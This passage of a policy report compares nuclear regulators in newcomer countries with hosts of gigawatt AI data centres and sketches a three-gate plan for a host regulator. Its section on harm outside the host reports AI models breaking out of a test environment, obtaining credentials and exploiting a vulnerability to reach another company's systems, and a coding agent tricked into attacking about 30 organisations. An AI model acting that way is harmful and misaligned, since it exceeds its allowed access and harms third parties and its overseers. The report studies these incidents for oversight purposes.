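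Chips are harder to disable once they are installed. Washington can block new shipments, but a host would feel the effect gradually as its existing chips aged. Ansari counts built-in controls that could halt a chip among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he surveys. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An American cloud operator, however, could probably close its customers' accounts as quickly as Anthropic withdrew its models.

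Hosting the chips does not necessarily make access more secure. Rozenshtein explains that export law applies more clearly to model weights than to remote use, because foreigners who use a model on American computers never receive the weights. A foreign data centre that serves the model needs its own copy of the weights, and sending that copy abroad is easier to classify as an export. A country that hosts the model may therefore be more legally exposed to an American order than one whose citizens only use it over the internet.

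A supplier's power to switch off a model could stop a dangerous model everywhere at once, which no reactor supplier can do. But the host country does not decide when that power is used. A regulator that suspended an American operator would have to consider whether the US government might respond by withdrawing more than the suspended service. The regulator would also have to plan for hospitals and ministries losing a model overnight, a problem that the nuclear method does not cover.

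Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to look for alternatives, as Europe did when it built the Galileo satellites even though GPS was controlled by the United States, its ally for decades. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run because its developer publishes the weights. A host that already has a copy is safe from withdrawal, but nobody can force a repair on that copy, and a tenant could cheaply strip out its safeguards.

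### Harm outside the host

Radiation can cross borders, but people near a reactor usually face the worst of it, so a host country has strong reasons to regulate its own plant. It has less reason to regulate the AI infrastructure it hosts.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into another company's systems. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Meta disclosed a similar break-in weeks later. If a company ran such a test on rented chips in Johor, the victims could be in Paris or São Paulo, and the Malaysian government might first learn of the break-in from the news.

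Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of the models as having gone rogue. In their view, the models did as instructed, and people had disabled the safeguards and failed to seal the environment. If they are right, a site inspector could help prevent this kind of accident. An inspector does not need to understand much about the model to check whether a test network has a route to the internet. But the inspector would have to know about the test, and existing AI regulation largely does not cover developers' internal tests.

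Misuse by customers is different. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign, but a government inspector in the data centre would have seen only servers running as usual.

Hosts may also lack the will to regulate. An AI host's regulator could neglect risks to people abroad, as the American nuclear regulator neglected risks to Filipinos in the Bataan case. The rent that the host receives from the data centre's operator could give the regulator a further reason to do so.

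### Three views on who should regulate

Supporters of a domestic licensing body can point out that only the host can lawfully send in inspectors, cut the power or order an evacuation. A domestic regulator also gives residents a decision they can challenge. The case for one has become easier to make as AI computing has grown. Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that AI, though often called intangible, relies on infrastructure that needs physical and cyber defence much as a nuclear plant does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that by 2030 a single leading training run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the whole Emirati campus at full size. Brundage considers computing easier to track than nuclear material, since one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines for them.

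The new body might, however, be weak or captured, and its authority would end at the border. *Beyond Training* concludes that none of its seven controls binds a foreign provider that does not sell into the country, or a state that runs its own models elsewhere. The UAE campus shows the danger of capture, since the regulator would have to supervise a company controlled by the president's brother. A licensing office would produce little but paperwork without the combination of autonomy, legitimacy and technical capacity that Backovsky and Bryson credit for the IAEA's success.

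Others think that the supplier state's rules, together with contracts and audits, are enough. Their best argument is that these already work, because American officials have the expertise and companies comply in order to get more chips. When the campus was announced, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate its data centres under "strong security guarantees", according to his department. Richardson and colleagues suggest that legal authority over American operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after chip controls. Contracts can also be more precise than statutes, and a host that adds its own regulator may only make operators answer the same questions twice.

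The June order is the strongest evidence for and against this view. It shows a supplier state acting within hours, whereas a new regulator takes years to learn its job. It also shows what happens when a decision has no published criteria and the people affected have no say in it. Richardson and colleagues expect chip controls to weaken if other countries develop substitutes, and they think American claims over operators would have to be negotiated with the hosts. Supplier rules also do not cover the host's water, grid or emergency services, and Malaysian officials have done their most useful work in those areas.

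A third group would regulate the developer, wherever the chips are. The developer trains the model, can repair or withdraw it, and sees how customers misuse it, as Anthropic did when it discovered the espionage campaign. A model can also be moved to another country before a regulator can open a case. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that companies may use a law's geographical limits to avoid its requirements while still serving customers in that country. Supervising a few developers would leave fewer gaps than having dozens of host countries supervise the same models separately.

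In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers let the government review powerful models before release (HSF Kramer, 2026). The framework is formally voluntary, but the law firm notes that it is backed by the threat of export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States can regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

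Open-weight models are the main problem for this third view. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can neither see how they are used nor withdraw them. Gomes argues that restrictions on access may drive users towards unsupervised providers. Rules about release also do not cover failures like the one in July, when a test inside the company caused the harm. The developer's home government also has no inspectors in Abu Dhabi and little interest in its reservoirs.

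The evidence best supports the third view on how a model behaves, the first on the site and the operator, and the second on chip smuggling and theft. Nuclear newcomers divide the work in a similar way. FANR, for example, accepted the Korean findings on the shared design and did its own review of the site. The remaining disagreement is about who may stop a working data centre when the host, the supplier state and the developer judge a danger differently. Neither the supplier state nor the developer has a duty to put the host's residents first, so a host that wants them protected needs someone with the power to act on their behalf. This supports a small regulator with a narrow remit much more strongly than one that tries to approve every model.

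### How much seven cases can show

Seven cases cannot show what makes a regulator succeed, and the four nuclear ones differ in almost everything that might matter, including supplier, decade, financing and political system.

None of these regulators has faced a major accident at a plant it licensed. Bataan never ran, Akkuyu had not loaded fuel by late November 2026, and Rooppur reached its first chain reaction only in October. Barakah has operated for fewer than 23 reactor-years. Even if bad regulation led to a severe accident once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, a rate no competent authority would accept, the chance of one in 23 reactor-years would be only about 2 per cent. Barakah's clean record is therefore compatible with either excellent or poor regulation.

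Wealth also makes the cases harder to compare, because the better Emirati record may reflect FANR's design, or the money that paid for foreign experts and a long wait, or both.

The UAE is nonetheless a useful comparison because it appears in the table twice. It created a regulator before it bought reactors but did not visibly do so before it built an AI campus. The state was rich and centralised in both cases, so wealth and political system cannot easily explain the difference. The shorter schedule may explain part of it. Outside expectations probably explain more. The IAEA had told newcomers, in a published method, to set up a regulator, and the UAE wanted other governments to trust its nuclear programme. In the AI chip sales, American officials asked for controls on the chips rather than for a regulator.

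The AI evidence is also thinner and more recent. Public information about the AI campus comes largely from press releases, export rules and anonymous sources, so some of the apparent gap between the nuclear and AI cases may arise because less has been disclosed about the AI campus.

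## A staged readiness plan for a country about to host AI computing

A country planning its first reactor can ask the IAEA to review its preparations, but a country about to host a gigawatt of AI chips has no obvious equivalent. Several international programmes assess national readiness for AI or train the officials who supervise it. They mostly deal with how a country uses AI, whereas a host also has to oversee what foreign companies run on its territory.

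### The help that exists

Three UN frameworks for assessing countries' AI readiness seem to treat data centres mainly as something a country needs in order to adopt AI. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps governments apply the agency's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and covers governance, regulation, culture, education, the economy and technological infrastructure. Bahrain was the second Gulf state to go through it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain's AI readiness*. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) makes a separate set of national assessments at governments' request, and *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026) draws on them. The UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, built the third framework from real AI projects (CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*).

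UNESCO also helps national authorities learn to supervise AI under the EU's AI Act, in partnership with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure and with EU funding. It has a wider network of AI supervisors. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* reports that SDAIA, one candidate to oversee the planned Saudi hubs, has joined it.

In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a volume from this work, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute argues that nuclear safety rules assume engineers can specify a system completely, which nobody can do for an AI model. This is another objection to licensing AI models, but engineers can specify a site's locks, power supplies and network connections. Zandermann advises inexperienced authorities to appoint someone to lead oversight and to start a library of cases,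 both of which are modest, inexpensive steps.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links government bodies that test advanced models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are not members.

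The UN's own efforts are broader and newer. In July 2026 representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework for a network of AI capacity-building centres, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). HIIG (2026), a Berlin institute that belongs to the network, says the members are mainly universities, research centres and civil-society organisations. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. He said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

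Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* objects that this kind of capacity-building relies on money and expertise from the big technology companies. The objection is serious for a regulator, because it would be learning its job from the companies it licenses.

Proposals for an agency like the IAEA address a host's problem more directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would begin by testing frontier models and would try out data centre audits and inspections only in its fifth and final phase. A separate agreement would stop advanced chips from going to any state whose regulatory regime the agency had not certified. According to the paper, building such institutions is likely to take years or decades.

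| Support | What it examines | Reach so far | Large computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's readiness assessment | National conditions for ethical use of AI | Dozens of countries | Infrastructure is one heading among several |
| UNDP's national assessments | Readiness to adopt AI | UNDP counts 26 finished and 10 under way | Not the subject |
| UNESCO's work with supervisors | Skills for supervising AI systems | EU authorities, plus a wider network | Not the subject |
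| Network of AI institutes | Methods for testing advanced models | 10 members | Models only |
| UN network of centres | Cooperation on research and training | More than 20 countries, by HIIG's count | Not the subject |
| Agency like the IAEA | Compliance, including data centre audits | None; still a proposal | Yes, if anyone builds it |

### Who could review a host

Certification would give a host a very strong reason to create a regulator, which the UAE's chip deals did not. But it would also discourage the candour that nuclear peer reviews depend on. Turkish and Bangladeshi officials showed foreign reviewers their vacancies and missing rules partly because a bad report had few consequences for them. Officials who could lose their chip supply over a bad report would have a strong reason to hide such gaps.

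*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of 24 tools used by the IAEA's safeguards department could help verify rules on AI. Those tools are for catching states that break their promises, whereas a host country needs something closer to an IRRS mission.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against any central agency in *Network architecture for global AI policy* because, in their view, AI changes too quickly, no single body will have the capacity to govern it, and overlapping networks can survive the failure of any one of them. Peer review fits this argument well, since half a dozen regulators could review one another without a treaty. If ten reviewers each spent ten days on a visit and ten on preparation, the review would take 200 working days in total, or less than one person-year. The reviewers would need to see few of the site's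 secrets because they would be examining the regulator's powers, staff and procedures.

Similar reviews of AI hosts would face two obstacles. IAEA missions work from published criteria, and nobody has written any for AI hosts. Geopolitics would also limit whom a host could invite. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes a body that China proposed, and a host that depends on American chips might hesitate to ask that body for reviewers.

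### An illustrative plan with three gates

The plan below is an illustration. No country has tested it, and its staff numbers and budgets are assumptions. A government can ignore the IAEA's milestones and still proceed, so the plan ties each gate to something the developer needs: a government signature, a power contract or an operating licence.

| Requirement | What the host should have | Nuclear finding behind it |
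|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1: before a commitment** | | |
| Powers | A rule that no minister signs before receiving written advice from a named lead official | All four governments chose a supplier before a well-staffed regulator could advise them |
| People | Five: the lead, a grid engineer, a water planner, a lawyer and a security specialist | The IAEA wants the regulator's future managers identified in Phase 1 |
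| Money | A two-year budget from the state | Loans for a plant do not normally cover preparation |
| Evidence | A published report on power, water, hazards and the reasons for hosting | Nobody independent judged the Bataan site before the money was spent |
| **Gate 2: before the contract for chips and power** | | |
| Powers | Authority to license the operator, enter the site, impose small fines and suspend work | Türkiye's regulator may be unable to fine anyone for breaking Russian rules |
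| People | 14, with experienced foreigners leading the technical work | The UAE made up for a late start by hiring people who had done the job before |
| Money | A fee fixed in law, with two years paid in advance | The Philippine law of 2025 keeps fees in a fund that executive offices may not redirect |
| Evidence | Published rules on security, customer checks and incidents, repeated in the contract | Requirements added after signing cause disputes over who pays |
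| **Gate 3: before the first tenant runs** | | |
| Powers | An operating licence that only the regulator can grant, building by building | Fuel loading at Rooppur could not start without the regulator's licence |
| People | 30, including inspectors who know the finished building | A year before its reactor was due, Türkiye had no approved inspection programme for start-up |
| Money | Pay close to what the operator offers its security staff | The IAEA warns that both will be hiring the same people |
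| Evidence | An independent audit, a surprise inspection, a mock theft of model weights, and a dated list of open faults | Countries cited laws to IAEA missions as proof that they were ready |

The first gate has to allow for a refusal, as Phase 1 does, so a minister should have to explain why the country needs to host at all. Many governments want AI for their hospitals, schools and farms, which does not require a gigawatt site. A UN scientific panel found that countries can adapt openly available models at modest cost, using rented computing and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that expertise, institutions and the ability to evaluate AI matter as well as chips. A government may still want to host for the tax revenue or diplomatic value, but it should say so and compare those gains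 with the electricity the site would use.

### A gigawatt in 24 months

Suppose a middle-income country has a telecoms regulator, a cyber security agency and a power grid with a peak demand of 12 gigawatts, but nobody who oversees AI computing. A foreign developer proposes a 1-gigawatt site with American chips and promises that the first tenant will start in 24 months. That is very fast, since Epoch AI's forecast for the first gigawatt in the UAE implied about 32 months from the announcement.

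| Month | The site | The regulator | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer makes its proposal | Cabinet appoints the lead official | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 1: government decides whether to commit | Publishes its report on the site | 5 |
| 9 | Gate 2: developer signs for chips and power | Licensing rules are in force; foreign experts arrive | 14 |
| 18 | First chips arrive | Inspects deliveries and rehearses an incident | 22 |
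| 24 | Gate 3: first tenant starts | Grants or refuses the licence for the first building | 30 |

The report at month 3 would deal with matters that local engineers already understand. The site would draw about 8 per cent of the grid's peak, and the grid operator would have to show that the system could survive the site's sudden disconnection. The cooling method would also need to be chosen early. At the rates Syed and colleagues modelled for the UAE, a gigawatt of chips would consume about 26 billion litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, and under half a billion with immersion cooling.

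Passing the law is probably the tightest deadline in the schedule. Nine months is very little time for a parliament, and a hurried decree can fail, as Türkiye's did in 2021. The host could start with powers it already has by writing the regulator's requirements into the site's grid connection agreement. The electricity company would then have grounds to reduce supply if the operator broke them. Reducing supply is too severe a response to small breaches, so the agreement should also set modest financial penalties for those.

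The 30 people at month 24 would include 12 security inspectors. Six more would staff an incident desk, since keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people. Four would deal with the site and grid, four with law and enforcement, and two would interpret other governments' model tests. The remaining two would manage the office.

Scholarships cannot supply any of these inspectors in time. If the government announced a scheme on the first day, students might start a two-year master's degree in month 8 and finish in month 32. A year of supervised inspection work, the period set in Türkiye's rules, would take them to month 44, almost two years after the first tenant started. Türkiye's scholarships were also slow to fill posts at its nuclear regulator.

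The host should start the scholarships anyway. Foreign experts who arrive in month 9 on three-year contracts will leave in month 45, just as the first scholars qualify. That leaves one month for the handover, so some experts will need a fourth year.

Most of the first inspectors would have to be people who already inspect something else, such as bank computer systems, telecoms exchanges or power stations. In this example they fill 18 of the 30 posts. They know how to read logs, question managers and write findings that survive an appeal. Six months in one of the operator's existing data centres could teach them much of what else they need to know.

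Foreign specialists, seconded by their governments or hired on contract, would fill the other 12. The institutes that test models could lend one or two people to interpret test results, but testing models does little to prepare someone to inspect a building. Security inspectors would more likely come from financial supervisors, defence agencies and audit firms.

The specialists' nationality also matters. A host with American chips and an American operator should follow the example of the UAE's nuclear regulator rather than Bangladesh's and look for some of its specialists outside the United States, in countries such as Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

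Several countries could share specialists who are hard to find. If a team of five visited each large site four times a year, for two weeks each time, each site would need 200 working days of expert time a year. A shared pool of 12 experts, each able to travel 110 days a year, could cover six sites. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), and inspectors would be much cheaper to share than chips. The pool of experts would be least reliable in an attack on several countries at once, such as the one in the Gulf in March 2026, because every member would need it. Some governments would also refuse to admit a neighbour's officials to a site near a military base.

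### Paying for the regulator

The staff in this example would work about 32 person-years before the first tenant starts. At $300,000 per person-year, a high figure that allows for foreign specialists, they would cost just under $10 million. Audits and technical studies would add $5 million, bringing the total to about $15 million.

The IAEA's ratio of 5 to 10 per cent would give a very different estimate. A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $30 billion, judging by the UAE's first cluster, so preparation would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. That would pay the salaries of 2,500 to 5,000 people for two years, at least nine times the staff of the UAE's nuclear regulator.

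The ratio does not transfer to an AI campus because most of the labour behind it is the owner/operator's, and a campus's foreign operator usually brings its own staff. The price of the campus is also a poor guide to the regulator's workload, because most of it goes on chips. If chips doubled in price, applying the ratio would greatly increase the budget even though there would be nothing more to inspect.

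The $15 million in this example is 0.05 per cent of the site's price. Other hosts should not copy that percentage either, because a site a tenth of the size would need most of the same staff. They should instead base staffing on the number of sites, tenants and inspections.

Once the site is running, 30 staff and a budget for outside tests would cost about $12 million a year. An annual fee of $12,000 per megawatt of contracted power would cover this. The fee would be under 2 per cent of the site's electricity bill if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the site runs constantly.

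With only one large site, however, one company would pay almost everything. A regulator that suspended the operator might then cut off its own income. Several rules would reduce this danger:

- The law sets the fee, so the operator cannot bargain over it each year.
- The fee depends on contracted power, and the operator owes it even while the regulator has suspended the site.
- The operator pays two years' fees, or $24 million, at Gate 2, and the regulator holds them as a reserve.
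- Every data centre above a modest size pays the same rate.
- The regulator returns any surplus, so that it gains nothing from approving more megawatts.

These rules protect the regulator's salaries, but a finance minister who needs the operator's taxes could still put pressure on the regulator, so the people who decide on licences also need secure terms of office.

### Terms to secure before signing

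A developer is most willing to accept conditions before it has power and land. The host should settle at least these terms by Gate 2:

- **Inspection access.** Named officials may enter without notice and see access logs, network plans and staff screening records. The operator must impose the same duty on its tenants, because a tenant may run the most dangerous tests. The host should also ask the supplier state to recognise its inspectors in the export licence, since rules that keep unauthorised people away from the chips could otherwise keep them out.
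- **Incident notice.** The operator tells the regulator within 24 hours of a break-in, a suspected theft of model weights, serious physical damage or a test that escapes its isolated network. This applies even when the operator must also report to its home government.
- **Audit results.** The regulator receives the full report, including faults, and not just a certificate. It chooses the auditor from an agreed list.
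- **Training.** The operator takes the regulator's recruits into its existing data centres, starting soon after the contract. The company teaches them how such sites work, and the regulator sets and marks their examination.
- **Suspension and withdrawal.** The contract states how the host can halt a service, and how much warning and help it gets if the supplier withdraws one.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a similar demand at the November summit. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a switch to cut off a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, she agreed and said "it has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

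Some companies have already made public promises that a host could turn into contract terms. Nine governments, including Bahrain's, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). All signatories accept oversight by national authorities, and developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways of shutting down models within their control.

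The declaration is not a contract, and phrases such as "where appropriate" give the companies wide discretion. Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia were not among the signatories on 9 November. The declaration also contains little about the buildings, so a host would have to write the operator's duties itself. It is still useful in a negotiation, because Microsoft or OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse a commitment it had already made publicly.

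### Whether gates drive investment away

A developer can take its chips to a neighbouring country, and few costs matter more to it than delay. If the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a 100-megawatt American site holds at ten times the size, a year's delay would cost a 1-gigawatt site about $5.5 billion, and a gate that held up the project for a month would cost the developer about $450 million. A small country competing with richer neighbours therefore has reason to fear that such a gate would drive the developer away.

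By the same figures, the regulator's entire budget for its first two years equals the cost of one day of delay, so shortening approval by a week would pay for the office several times over. The gates need not add time if the regulator works while the builders do. Only the third could hold up a finished building, and by then inspectors would have been on the site for months.

Deadlines would also help. The regulator could have 60 days to decide at Gate 2 and 30 at Gate 3, and would publish its reasons. If it missed a deadline, it would refund part of the fee, but the project would still wait, because automatic approval would reward a developer for overloading a small office. Investors seem to value this kind of certainty. At a roundtable that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, helped to convene in early 2026, participants asked governments to make permits more predictable. Financing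 deals in Malaysia also stalled while investors waited for the American rule on remote access.

In Johor, the number of operating data centres almost doubled in about two years, even though the state's committee had turned some applicants away. But Johor had a queue of applicants and is next to Singapore. A country without such advantages should expect to lose some projects.

The Atlantic Council's participants also saw electricity as the main limit on new data centres, which suggests that a host with a spare gigawatt can ask more of developers than a host without one. Neighbouring countries would all bargain from a stronger position if they set common terms. At the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept agreed security principles to enter a market. Among the Gulf states, only Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, so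 a developer that disliked its terms could go to a nearby state that had not signed.

A host country that must make concessions to keep a project should first give up the fee, which its treasury could pay, and then the training places, which it could buy elsewhere. It should keep inspection access and incident notice to the end, because without them its regulator could not tell whether the operator was keeping any of its other promises.
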